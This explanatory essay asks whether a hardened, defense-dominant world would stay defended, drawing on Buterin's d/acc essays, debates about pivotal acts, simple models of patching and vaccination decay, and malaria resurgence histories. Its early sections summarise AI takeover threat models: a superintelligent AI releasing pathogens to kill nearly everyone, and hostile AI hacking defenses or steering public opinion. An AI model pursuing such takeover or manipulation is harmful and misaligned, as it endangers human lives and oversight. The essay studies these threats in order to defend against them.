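# Whether a defense-dominant world stays defended: upkeep and complacency

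## What is a defense-dominant state, and why might it not last?

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack something compared with how hard it is to protect it. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars ask whether the weapons and terrain of a period make it easier to seize territory or to hold it. It also applies to computer security, where an attacker looks for one flaw that will let him into a system and the defender tries to leave none. In epidemic control, the attacker is a pathogen or the person who released it, and the defenses include vaccines, clean air and quarantine. Defense has the advantage when an attack takes more resources than it is worth to the attacker. In a defense-dominant state, defense has this advantage against the threats that matter most, so serious attacks are rare or fail. Hardening is the work of reaching that state by changing systems,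 buildings, bodies or institutions so that attacks on them fail more often.

Theory gives some support to the intuition that a defense-dominant world is a good one to live in. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Welfare in the model is highest when defense has a strong advantage, because attacking is difficult and each state needs only a light burden of arms to deter the other. Even then, keeping the peace requires some spending on arms. As offense gains ground, welfare falls and then partly recovers, so a world that slid slowly out of defense dominance would get worse for some time before it got any better.

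The clearest numbers come from disease. A pathogen's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody has immunity. An outbreak grows while the average number actually infected by each person stays above 1, and dies out when it drops below. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum and the best-known advocate of a hardened world, guessed that better indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, that tests which tell infected people at once to stay home could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If he is right, these defenses would together cut transmission by a factor of 18. Textbooks usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, so measles would be at or below the threshold. Buterin thinks far larger reductions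 are possible.

Because the factors multiply, a weakness in one layer reduces the total protection. If the air filters clog until they cut transmission only twofold, the total reduction falls from 18-fold to 9-fold. Each person infected with a pathogen whose R0 is 18 then infects two others on average, and the outbreak doubles with every round of infection, even though the tests and immune boosters work as well as before.

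Buterin argues that software defenders can gain the advantage by looking for bugs first. He grants that this is more optimistic than the view of many security professionals, who think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly and deter attackers. He also concedes that attackers will find plenty of bugs while only they have a superhuman bug-finder. Once everybody has one, he says, developers can run it before releasing their code, and attackers who run it afterwards will find nothing. He expects bugs to survive where people cannot state exactly what they want a program to do, and in unimportant software, where firms would rather write more code than safer code, but not in the systems that keep people alive. This advantage depends on developers checking every release before attackers can.

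### Hardening as the way out

Buterin set out the wider program in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that many people on both sides of the AI debate liked. He called the program d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. The proposal is to speed up technologies that protect people, rather than those that help people attack, without handing power to a central authority. He thinks these two goals belong together because when attack is easy, people look for a protector, who may never step down. Switzerland kept its unusually devolved government partly because mountains made it hard to invade, while on the Eurasian steppe, where conquest was easy, power became more centralized.

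A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described what life in such a world might be like. It is 2042, and a new virus is spreading. Monitoring of wastewater and social media caught the previous two potential pandemics early. This time most people do nothing, because filtered air already slows transmission. A software update lets pocket testers recognize the virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home after a positive test, and within two months a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid has disappeared. Buterin doesn't say who replaced the filters in the years between outbreaks. Elsewhere in the essay he worries that much defensive work has no business model, and that popularity-based funding overlooks obscure projects on which others depend.

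Buterin's 2025 reply to *AI 2027* applies the program to hostile AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligent system releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses stay the same. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Kokotajlo has since replied. The defense also doesn't have to stop an attack completely, because an AI that already holds a comfortable position might not risk an attack with a high chance of even partly failing.

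Buterin names three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security and not be puppets of the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control public discussion so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves. The third precondition can also fail if people lose interest on their own, though Buterin has in mind an AI that persuades them. He calls both his argument and the scenario he is answering speculative.

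Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), had made a similar argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he held that aligned AI systems can gradually reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and consuming the "free energy" that a hostile AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has yet taken, such as unpatched servers or easy profits in a badly run market. If ordinary AI systems have already found the flaws and earned the profits, a hostile newcomer has little to work with, and no single act has to be decisive.

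Much depends on how quickly AI improves. Christiano expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, so that weaker systems will have been at work for some time before any system could overpower humanity. If one system leaps ahead in weeks, most of the openings it could exploit will still be there. Law-abiding systems will also leave some openings, since they will not steal the poorly guarded computing power that a hostile system would. Fixing a server removes one opening, but next year's software brings others, so the work of removing them has to continue. Christiano is also wary of relying on institutions. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI disempowers humanity, and Covid lowered his confidence that people would rise to such a challenge.

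### One act or many

The rival picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the "Eliezer" of Christiano's title. A pivotal act is a single action that ends the period of acute danger, and people who discuss the idea usually imagine someone doing it with powerful AI. Yudkowsky's placeholder example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes his reasoning at length, and agrees with part of it, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). Yudkowsky argues that preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power over the world, and that an AI with that much power would not be too weak to be dangerous. He adds that gentler projects, such as using AI to improve public debate, would not stop a rival laboratory six months later. He concludes, "There are no pivotal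 weak acts." Whoever performs a strong one becomes, at least for a while, a decisive actor, meaning one state, company or AI system able to impose safety on everyone else.

Christiano objects that the power to restrict the world's computers is also the power to dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it that way and respond. Critch worries that a laboratory merely planning to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten them into racing to get there first, and would have to hire people willing to break property laws and cross borders. He wants humanity to aim at a pivotal outcome through a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do a part. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet together with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal process if several states and companies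 each built pieces of it, rather than a pivotal act imposed by one institution.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. His objection to Critch's example is fair, but it mostly doesn't apply to Buterin's proposal, because filters and secure code don't require anyone to police others. Buterin describes the difference as armoring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves.

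The pivotal act needs upkeep too, though neither side dwells on this. Burning the existing chips only delays the danger until factories replace them, unless somebody keeps preventing that. A decisive actor would do this continuing work itself. In a hardened world without one, thousands of agencies, firms and households have to maintain the defenses, each with other things to do.

### Buying time and ending the risk

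A measure buys time if the danger it postpones will return when the measure stops. It ends the risk if the danger stays away without further extraordinary effort. Buterin says that some of his own proposals only buy time. One would make users and developers of AI legally liable for harm. Another is a hardware pause that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, perhaps using chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a permission every week. He calls both "temporary stopgaps" because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he asked everyone who wants delay what they are buying time for.

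Buterin's answer is a hardened world, which is a good answer only if that world stays hardened. If its defenses decayed over twenty years, hardening would turn out to be a longer and more expensive way to buy time, and the danger would return when offensive technology was twenty years more advanced. In arguing for a pause, Buterin says that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of work done in complacency. But wartime mode would end once the defenses succeeded, and their upkeep would fall to people working in the complacent conditions he considers far less productive.

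Defenses can also fail because attackers improve. In ancient China the Mohists, a philosophical school, helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasion until siege technology caught up. AI raises a third difficulty. Some people hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, but Buterin doubts that this balance would last by itself. Ethereum has tried for years to stop any one program from running most of its network. The share run by the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45, which he credits to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than the market. He fears that if AIs were stronger than people, nothing could restore the balance once it was lost.

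### Why success is a problem

The central worry is that the public can't tell from the number of successful attacks whether the defense is working or the threat is small. If attackers make T serious attempts a year and the defense stops a share e of them, the public sees T × (1 − e) successful attacks. It sees one if there are a hundred attempts and the defense stops 99 percent of them, and also one if there is a single attempt and no defense. Scrapping the defense would multiply the harm a hundredfold in the first case and make no difference in the second.

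Specialists who can count the blocked attempts are better placed to see the threat for a time. But a defense-dominant state makes attacking unprofitable, so attackers stop trying, T falls, and the specialists have fewer attempts to record. The defense still needs upkeep every year, meaning the continuing work and money that keep it as strong as it was. Success removes the evidence that this upkeep is necessary, while its cost remains visible. Complacency is the drop in protective effort that follows when people rarely see a threat, even though the danger remains.

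Buterin describes a similar pattern after Covid, which he says ended as a media event on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Vaccine programs then stalled. Air filtering made no progress, although he says everyone approves of it in theory, and he thinks the neglected basics would cost governments at most $5 billion. Covid was still killing people, so these efforts faltered more because people's attention had moved on than because success had hidden the threat. People are unlikely to pay more attention to a disease they have not seen for thirty years.

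How much complacency matters depends on the kind of defense. A standing defense works only while someone keeps running it. The classic examples are insect control against malaria and patching, the routine repair of flaws in software already in use. A built-in defense keeps working with little effort until someone undoes it. Buterin's example is piped clean water. He cites the nineteenth-century engineers who beat cholera and wants to do for air what they did for water. In computing, the equivalent is memory-safe code, written in a programming language that rules out a family of flaws in which a program reads or overwrites memory it should not touch. Piped water still needs some upkeep, since pipes corrode and waterworks need staff, but it stays clean even if the city forgets about cholera.

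Removing the threat means eliminating the source of danger. Smallpox is the standard example: after the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, countries could stop vaccinating without the disease returning. Removal looks mostly infeasible for engineered pathogens and hostile AI, because many people have or will have the knowledge and equipment to make them. Burning the GPUs would be an attempt at removal, but an incomplete one.

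Buterin's 2042 mixes built-in defenses with standing ones. The wastewater monitoring, the testers that need new software and the laboratories ready to make vaccines are standing defenses. The air filters seem built-in to the people who use them, but somebody has to change them. An exchange under Critch's post suggests that this mixture is hard to avoid. One commenter argued that engineers can already make systems that are close to unhackable, with fixed code, special-purpose hardware, redundant computers and very few inputs. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could not be built that way, because it would have to take in messy data from unsafe systems and accept constant updates. If that is right, protection against an enemy who adapts will always include some defenses that someone must keep running.

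Nobody has yet lived in a world hardened against engineered plagues or hostile AI, so most of the evidence on whether one would last comes by analogy from malaria, livestock pests, floods, ordinary epidemics and software repair. Defenses might be harder to maintain than these cases suggest, because a patient human or AI attacker could wait for budget cuts before striking, which mosquitoes can't do. They might also be easier to maintain, because machines might do the tedious work that people had to do in the fight against malaria.

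## How much upkeep does a defense need, and how fast does it fail without it?

How long a neglected defense holds depends on how fast weaknesses build up and how fast someone fixes them. Some defenses weaken from the first day of neglect, while others seem to work perfectly for a decade and then fail within months.

### A stock of flaws

Suppose new software and devices bring n security flaws into a country's computer systems each year, and defenders fix d × S flaws a year, where S is the number currently open. S then changes by n − d × S a year and settles at n/d, where fixes match new flaws. If n = 1,000 and d = 0.5, S settles at 2,000 and the average flaw stays open for two years.

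Then a budget cut lowers d to 0.25. Defenders initially fix 500 flaws a year while 1,000 arrive, so the stock grows. Repairs rise in proportion to the stock, so its growth slows until it settles at 4,000. After t years the number of open flaws is 4,000 − 2,000 × exp(−0.25t), where exp is the exponential function. The stock reaches 3,000, halfway to its new level, when exp(−0.25t) = 0.5, or after ln 2 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.8 years. After ten years it is about 3,840.

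This kind of decay starts at once, but it is gradual and fairly easy to reverse. If funding returns and d goes back to 0.5, the stock of open flaws moves halfway back to 2,000 in 1.4 years. Someone has to notice the decay first, though, and counting fixes, a common measure, would mislead them. Defenders fixed 1,000 flaws a year before the cut. That number drops to 500 just after the cut, then climbs back towards 1,000 as the stock approaches 4,000, because defenders now fix a quarter of the stock each year. A manager who counts fixes would see a dip and a full recovery, while attackers had twice as many open flaws to choose from.

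The arrival rate matters as much as the repair rate. If firms write twice as many flaws into their products, the stock doubles even though defenders work as hard as ever. A built-in defense such as memory-safe code lowers the arrival rate. Halving n to 500 would bring the stock back to 2,000 even with the reduced rate of fixing. These numbers are invented, and finding out how long real flaws survive would take measurement.

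The model's assumption of a constant d favors the defenders, because it means they fix more flaws whenever there are more to fix, as if their staff grew with the backlog. If a team of fixed size can fix at most 900 flaws a year and 1,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 every year and never levels off. A small shortfall in upkeep then does more harm the longer it lasts.

### A pool of unprotected people

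Vaccination fails differently because it has a threshold. If a share s of the population is susceptible (not immune), each infected person infects R0 × s others on average. An outbreak can grow only when this number is above 1, which means s is above 1/R0. Vaccinators therefore have to keep the immune share above 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. For a disease with an R0 of 15, in the usual range for measles, an outbreak can grow once more than 6.7 percent of people are susceptible.

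A hypothetical population has a constant size, a life expectancy of 70 years, and the same death rate at every age. Clinics immunize 95 percent of newborns, the protection never wears off, and the disease is absent, so nobody becomes immune by catching it. The susceptible share remains at 5 percent, and each infected person would infect only 0.75 others. Then newborn coverage falls to 85 percent and stays there.

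Each year, newborns replace 1/70 of the population, and 15 percent of them are susceptible instead of 5 percent. The susceptible share therefore rises by 0.10/70, or about 0.14 percentage points, in the first year. At that pace, it would rise the 1.67 points to the threshold in just under 12 years, but the rise slows a little because some susceptible people die. The exact expression is s = 0.15 − 0.10 × exp(−t/70), which reaches 0.0667 when exp(−t/70) = 0.833, after 12.8 years.

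The same calculation for other cuts gives the following waits.

| Coverage of newborns falls from 95% to | Years until an outbreak can spread |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28 |
| 85% | 13 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 0% | 1.2 |

If coverage stayed above 93.3 percent, the outbreak would never happen. A health minister who let coverage slip to 85 percent could truthfully claim twelve years without an epidemic. The epidemic would come under the next government, and people might well blame that government for it.

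Restoring coverage doesn't undo the damage quickly either. If clinics go back to immunizing 95 percent of newborns in year 13, the children they missed are still susceptible. The susceptible share falls back towards 5 percent, but it takes about 49 years to get halfway there, because people leave the susceptible group only when they die. Repairing the lapse faster requires finding and immunizing the older children who were missed.

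The wait depends heavily on R0, which nobody knows exactly. If R0 is 18 rather than 15, the threshold falls to 5.6 percent and the wait shrinks from 13 years to 4. If R0 is 20, there is no margin to begin with.

If each case infects R others on average and R is below 1, one infection from abroad leads to an average of about 1 + R + R² + ..., or 1/(1 − R), cases, including the first. In the example, this average is 4 at the start, 7 after five years and 20 after ten. Health officials who trace every imported case could therefore detect this kind of lapse from the longer chains of infection well before R reaches 1, if enough cases arrived to show a trend.

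Some evidence suggests that such warnings exist in real data. *Ecologists detect warning signals of malaria outbreak* (Gavrilles, 2020) describes University of Georgia research that found early signals of a 1993 resurgence of malaria in Kenya in case reports from roughly the ten years before it. The researchers already knew when the outbreak had happened. Raising the alarm in advance, without too many false alarms, is harder and requires someone to keep collecting case reports through the quiet years.

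### The honeymoon period

Epidemiologists call the years of low incidence that can follow the start of mass vaccination the "honeymoon period". McLean (1987) used the term in a doctoral thesis, and McLean and Anderson (1988) used it in *Measles in developing countries. Part II. The predicted impact of mass vaccination*. The 1988 paper simulated a population of 200,000 with high birth rates and fast measles transmission, in which vaccination of nine-month-old babies began in the fourth year. Cases fell to almost nothing, but measles came back some years later, and epidemics then recurred slightly further apart than before vaccination.

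Vaccination coverage in this simulation stayed constant at 50, 75 or 80 percent, which was never enough to stop measles for good. Vaccination reduced the number of susceptible children to below the level at which the virus can spread, and then births slowly raised it again. This took longer at higher coverage, so the better programs had longer honeymoons before measles returned. A defense that was always too weak can therefore look strong enough for years. McLean and Anderson warned health planners that a major epidemic might follow early success, and that it would not necessarily mean fewer parents were bringing their children to be vaccinated.

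Corey and Noymer (2016), in *A 'post-honeymoon' measles epidemic in Burundi*, tested the idea against a large measles epidemic that struck the Muyinga sector of Burundi in 1988–89, after vaccination began there with a mass campaign in 1981. They built a model with local birth and death rates and compared the ages of the simulated patients with those of the real ones. The match was rough but reasonable. For example, 23 percent of simulated cases were in babies aged 6 to 11 months, compared with 27 percent of real cases.

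Corey and Noymer then varied net immunization, which is coverage multiplied by the share of doses that work. Below 80 percent, an epidemic came within 15 years whatever the rate of population growth. At 95 percent, measles did not return within the 25 years they simulated. Permanent suppression took more than 90 percent, which means reaching about 95 percent of children with a vaccine that works 95 percent of the time. At 75 percent, the expected number of cases between epidemics fell below one. They say this could arguably be called temporary elimination, though the population was still open to a large outbreak. In their model, a fraction of a case can start the next epidemic, and infections from neighboring districts are ignored, so the exact dates are less reliable than the ranking of the immunization levels.

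High vaccination coverage can also hide a lapse in upkeep. Vaccine that gets warm on the way to a rural clinic may not work, but the clinic still records the child as vaccinated. If 95 percent of children get a dose and only 90 percent of doses work, net immunization is 85.5 percent, but recorded coverage is still 95 percent.

Catch-up campaigns, which vaccinate every child in an age range at once, can make up for much of this. In one set of simulations, routine clinics reached 65 percent of children with a vaccine that worked three times in four, and well-designed campaigns still kept measles under control. So upkeep doesn't have to be continuous, but in the simulations longer gaps between campaigns meant that they had to include older children too.

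### Resurgence as a return to equilibrium

*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) quotes a 1998 WHO document in which José Nájera, a WHO specialist, described a resurgence as "the return to a state of equilibrium which has been disturbed". Climate, mosquitoes, housing and wealth give each place a potential for malaria, measured by its R0. Spraying and nets push cases below the level that this potential would produce, but they usually leave the potential itself unchanged, so cases climb back when these measures stop.

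On this view, a standing defense keeps a threat below its resting level, and if the defense stops, the same force that first brought the threat to that level brings it back. A built-in defense lowers the resting level. Economic development can slowly do this for malaria, until a country no longer needs active control. In the flaw model, patching likewise keeps the stock of flaws down only while it continues, whereas better ways of writing software lower the level to which the stock returns.

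In *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*, Yukich and Chitnis (2017) used simulations to study whether malaria programs can ever stop. Vector control means measures against the mosquitoes that carry the parasite. Their main runs simulated a community of 10,000 people with mosquitoes like those of western Kenya. After three years without nets, workers handed out insecticide-treated nets in four rounds, three years apart. Distribution then stopped, and the simulation continued for 20 more years. Yukich and Chitnis varied the original intensity of malaria, the share of people sleeping under nets, the rate at which infections arrived from elsewhere, the quality of treatment and the amount of testing. They also used 14 versions of the malaria model, and completed 100,776 runs.

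They counted malaria as eliminated if new infections in some year fell close to the number that imported cases alone would explain, and as resurgent if infections later rose well above that number. Malaria resurged in 55 percent of all runs. That figure overstates the effect of stopping, because a quarter of the runs had no nets, and nearly all of those counted as resurgent because malaria had never gone away. Without the no-net runs, the share is 42 percent. Malaria returned in 36 percent of the runs in which it had been eliminated, which is the most informative of the three figures.

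Malaria resurged in a third of runs where nets had covered 80 percent of people, against more than half at 20 percent coverage. The intensity of transmission before the nets came mattered most. Across all runs, malaria resurged in 22 percent of places where an adult had received one infectious bite every ten years, and in 90 percent of places where an adult had received five a year. It was also less likely to return where few infections were imported. Yukich and Chitnis conclude that a program willing to accept a 20 percent risk of resurgence can stop only where adults used to receive fewer than one infectious bite a year, more than half of patients get effective treatment, and nets reached over 80 percent of people. Even then, they want surveillance to continue for a long time.

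The best guide to the danger is thus how bad malaria was before anyone fought it. Nobody can measure that while the nets are working, so a program without good old records has to guess. Monitoring cases after stopping may not give a quick answer either. Yukich and Chitnis describe a field trial in a place with little malaria, where workers sprayed insecticide for about three years and cases fell by nearly 90 percent. After spraying ended, mosquito numbers took about five years to match those of an unsprayed area nearby, and malaria took nearly ten. The trial's researchers reported no resurgence, but a check three years after spraying ended would have looked even more reassuring and given a false picture of the long-term risk.

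The simulations may be too pessimistic about rich or developing countries, because they hold each place's potential for malaria fixed for 20 years, with no better housing or economic growth. Greece, Italy and the United States stayed free of malaria after widespread spraying stopped, though they have had small outbreaks and still sometimes use insecticide. A review that Yukich and Chitnis cite found that many countries that eliminated malaria had a low risk of its return. This may be because people who have lost their immunity fall ill when infected and go to a doctor, who can treat them before mosquitoes pass the parasite on. But countries that eliminated malaria also differed in other ways from those that didn't, and none of the thirty with enough data was in sub-Saharan Africa.

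### Attackers who choose their moment

In all these disease models, new infections arrive by chance. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Holding the Line* that the risk of malaria returning to a country that has eliminated it depends on the local potential for transmission and the rate at which new sources of infection come in. Yukich and Chitnis draw the number of imported infections at random, which suits malaria well because travelers bring it home whether or not the spraying budget has just been cut.

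A country that lets its defenses lapse may avoid an epidemic by luck. If a stray infection reaches the country once every ten years on average, and a lapse leaves it open to an epidemic for two years, the probability that an infection arrives during the lapse is about 18 percent. If an attacker is watching for the lapse and has a pathogen ready, the probability is close to 100 percent. Against such an attacker, the average strength of a defense over the decade matters much less than its strength in its worst year.

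An attacker can also choose the place. The vaccination model assumes a well-mixed population with 5 percent susceptible, but that average could include a town where 20 percent are susceptible. The flaw model counts all flaws alike, but an attacker needs only one that gives access to the target. Someone able to alter a pathogen could also reduce the margin directly. Raising the R0 of a measles-like virus from 15 to 18, with the vaccine still fully effective, would cut the grace period in the example from 13 years to 4, and a virus that escaped the vaccine would eliminate it.

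When health officials cannot see a drop in protection, an enemy may find it just as hard to see, and a failed release of a pathogen could alert the country to its weakness. Weaknesses in software are easier to find, because an attacker can scan thousands of machines for open flaws with little effort and often without anyone objecting. Constant small attacks would help the defenders, though, by revealing weak points and reminding people why they pay for upkeep.

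## How often have beaten threats come back, and why?

The largest collection of beaten threats that came back is about malaria. Cohen and colleagues searched medical databases in 2011 for reports of malaria rising again after control, and found 75 resurgences in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s. They treat resurgence as a return to equilibrium. They counted a resurgence only if deliberate measures had first reduced malaria and cases then rose for more than one season, which excluded, for example, a Jamaican outbreak 44 years after the country had eliminated the disease.

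Two reviewers then listed every cause that anyone had proposed for each resurgence. Most had several, so the numbers below overlap.

| Proposed cause | Resurgences, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Weaker control program, for any reason | 68 |
| – shortage of money or supplies | 37 |
| – complacency, administrative problems or poor execution | 32 |
| – deliberate stopping | 17 |
| – war or disaster | 17 |
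| – residents no longer cooperating | 7 |
| – reason not given | 7 |
| Conditions more favorable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 |

(The abstract gives 39 for shortages, not 37.) In most of these cases, people had tools that still worked but stopped using them widely enough. But resistance contributed indirectly by forcing some programs to switch from cheap DDT to insecticides they could not afford.

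### Money, complacency and deliberate stopping

India is the clearest case of malaria returning because of a shortage, in this case of DDT. At the end of the 1950s the American aid agency USAID gave the country DDT for an eradication campaign. Annual cases fell from an estimated 100 million early in the century to about 100,000 in 1965. Then the American commitment ended. India could not buy or make enough DDT and fell more than 30 percent short in 1965–66. By 1976 it had 6 million cases a year. Many mosquitoes were resistant to DDT, but it still partly worked and other insecticides were effective, so Cohen and colleagues do not treat resistance as a primary cause.

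Some handovers failed because local governments could not afford to continue the work. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with WHO support cut the share of people carrying the malaria parasite to 2 percent or less. The local government became responsible for the cost in 1957, but spraying would have cost as much as the district's whole health budget. Spraying stopped, and malaria was rising sharply by 1959.

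By the 1950s, Swaziland (now Eswatini) had controlled malaria so well that it no longer looked like a public health problem. Funding fell as a result, and the malaria program's staff shrank from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed. New sugar plantations made the resurgence worse by bringing workers from Mozambique, some of them probably infected, into lowlands where malaria spreads easily.

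After Mauritius was certified as malaria-free, officials stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control, apparently not for lack of money. Malaria returned in 1975, after a natural disaster.

Other governments stopped malaria control on purpose. Sri Lanka cut its cases from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, and 11 of those 17 people had caught malaria abroad. In 1964 the country ended spraying, as WHO's eradication plan recommended for places that seemed to have interrupted transmission, though its surveillance was too weak to detect the remaining cases. It had 538,000 cases in 1969. In Zanzibar, spraying had reduced the share of people infected from 76 percent to under 5 percent when Sheikh Karume, the ruler, suspended it because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". Six years later the share on the main island was 54 percent. Many of the other deliberate stops were the planned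 ends of pilot projects, so they are weak evidence about complacency.

The table's categories overlap. Swaziland's shortage of money came from complacency, and Thailand's seems to have as well. Donors phased out their aid to Thailand in 1970, after the share of blood tests positive for malaria had fallen to 1.7 percent, and within six years the share had risen to 8 percent. The 32 cases in the complacency row also include ordinary mismanagement, so we can't tell from these figures how many resurgences happened because people had stopped worrying.

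The evidence for the causes is also thin. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with in-depth analysis, and the rest were assertions. Of those 45, 27 were weaker programs, 15 were conditions more favorable to malaria and 3 were resistance, the same order as in the full set. Cohen and colleagues did not check whether the claims were right, and they warn that the interests and employers of the people making them may have biased the results. Staff of a national program, for instance, have a reason not to blame it. Cohen and colleagues also collected only failures, so their data can't show how often successful defenses fail.

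### Why full elimination has held

Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *A sticky situation*, counted how often malaria resurged in countries that had tried to eliminate it. An earlier study had classified 99 completed attempts as 50 successes and 49 failures. Malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries that failed (73 percent) but in only four of the 50 that succeeded (8 percent), and two of those four have eliminated it again. Part of the gap comes from the classification, because a country where cases rebounded before reaching zero would count as a failure. The low rate among the successes is still surprising, because these countries have mosquitoes able to carry malaria, few now do much to suppress transmission, and travelers keep bringing the parasite in.

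Thirty of the successful countries recorded about 249,000 imported cases and only 5,000 infections caught locally, or one for every fifty imported cases. All of these countries once had an R0 above 1, so Smith and colleagues conclude that the potential for transmission has fallen at least fiftyfold.

The countries that succeeded may have been easy cases, but their advantages did not reliably predict whether malaria would resurge once Smith and colleagues accounted for whether a country had eliminated it. These countries were richer, with an average income of $7,598 a head against $2,069, and had three times as many doctors per person. Malaria had also been less common there in 1900. Yet fourteen countries stayed free of malaria despite being poorer than South Korea, the poorest country to achieve elimination and then lose it. Smith and colleagues call this analysis crude, which is hard to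 avoid with only four losses to explain.

They think elimination also makes transmission easier to stop, because people who have lost their immunity fall ill and seek treatment, whereas immune carriers feel well and go on infecting mosquitoes. Most people without immunity run a fever around the tenth day. In the most dangerous malaria parasite, the stage that infects mosquitoes takes about 12 days to mature, so prompt treatment can stop a patient from passing it on. The parasite then needs about two more weeks inside the mosquito, which gives health workers roughly a month to respond to an imported case.

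Smith and colleagues used a simple model of this in which the share of infections treated falls as immunity rises. Below a certain R0, treatment alone is enough to eliminate malaria. Above a second, higher value, malaria comes back whenever mosquito control stops. Between the two, the same place can stay either with or without malaria, depending on its history. There, malaria stays away after mosquito control stops only if control lasted until immunity faded. In one pair of simulations, malaria returned after five years of control but not after eight.

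A suppressed threat may not always climb back to its old level. A country that reaches zero cases and stays there long enough may settle at a new, lower level, whereas one that stops at a very low number may not. Sri Lanka came very close to zero, with six local malaria cases in 1963.

The protection still depends on a standing defense of clinics that can diagnose and treat malaria. But governments have many other reasons to keep clinics open, which may be why this kind of upkeep continues after interest in malaria fades. If it lapses, malaria could return, and *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* (2013) points out that a disease that returns after immunity has faded may make people sicker than it did before. It is also unclear whether the pattern would hold where transmission is very intense, as in much of Africa, because none of the model's assumptions has been tested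 there.

Resurgences can also be reversed. Newman (2012), in *Relegating malaria resurgences to history*, lists Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam among countries that substantially reduced malaria from the early 1990s by keeping up their efforts. All three had earlier resurgences on the list of 75. So did Suriname, which has since eliminated the disease, according to *Malaria Elimination in Suriname, Timor‐Leste and Georgia* (2026).

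### Short lapses, long lapses and sudden cuts

Bioko, an island of about 270,000 people in Equatorial Guinea, is an unusually well-measured case of malaria rising after prevention lapsed. The island had sprayed houses with insecticide since 2004. In 2024 negotiations with funders ran long, and most prevention work stopped until July. Spraying resumed in late September. Galick, Hergott and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island*, found that health facilities reported 15,121 confirmed cases in 2024, 41 percent more than the average of the previous three years. A household survey found malaria in 15.9 percent of people, up from 12.9 percent in 2023 and back to a level last seen about ten years earlier. Galick and colleagues estimate that uninterrupted control would have prevented about a quarter of the year's cases (95 percent confidence interval,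 12 to 36 percent).

The recovery was just as quick. By the end of 2024, monthly cases were close to what the model predicted for a year without any interruption. A new public hospital that opened in January might have raised the number of cases recorded, but cases there also fell once spraying resumed. The survey results are more mixed. Infections rose significantly above trend only in the district around the capital, and were below trend in two of the other three districts. Still, the lapse was partial, since clinics kept treating patients and people kept their bed nets, and a longer or fuller one would probably have done more damage. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022) describes the same sequence in Uganda, where malaria resurged rapidly after spraying stopped and came back under control when spraying restarted.

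The Huai River Basin in central China had a much longer lapse. By 1987 most of it had fewer than one malaria case a year per 10,000 people. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination*, traced what happened next in two places. In the city of Yongcheng, the disease control center spent an average of 9,820 yuan a year on malaria from 1987 to 1991. From 1992 to 2002 it spent nothing, and most of its 32 or so malaria staff left or were replaced by newcomers. Guoyang County's malaria budget fell only slightly, from 3,080 yuan a year to 2,736, but inflation cut its real value by 44 percent, and the county's malaria staff fell by about half.

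Malaria returned in 2003, after more than ten years, and peaked in 2006, when the basin had 62 percent of all cases in China. By then village doctors had lost the habit of suspecting malaria, laboratory workers were out of practice at finding the parasite under a microscope, and drugs and equipment were short. In Yongcheng in 2005, patients waited six days on average for a diagnosis, and one waited 66.

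Officials regained control with mass drug treatment, mosquito control and regular training for laboratory staff. The basin has had no local cases since the end of 2012. Health workers in China now have one day to report each imported case, until the third day to investigate it and until the seventh to act against further spread.

Judging by its yearly budgets, Yongcheng saved about 510,000 yuan in 2024 prices by spending nothing on malaria for eleven years. It then spent about 3.4 million yuan from 2007 to 2009, nearly seven times as much. The Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria control, paid for some of the work on top of that. The comparison is rough, because the old budget was small and might not have prevented the resurgence. Liu and colleagues also have no similar region that kept its funding to compare with, so they rely on the order of events. The city lost its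 malaria funding and staff before the resurgence, and the mosquitoes had never left.

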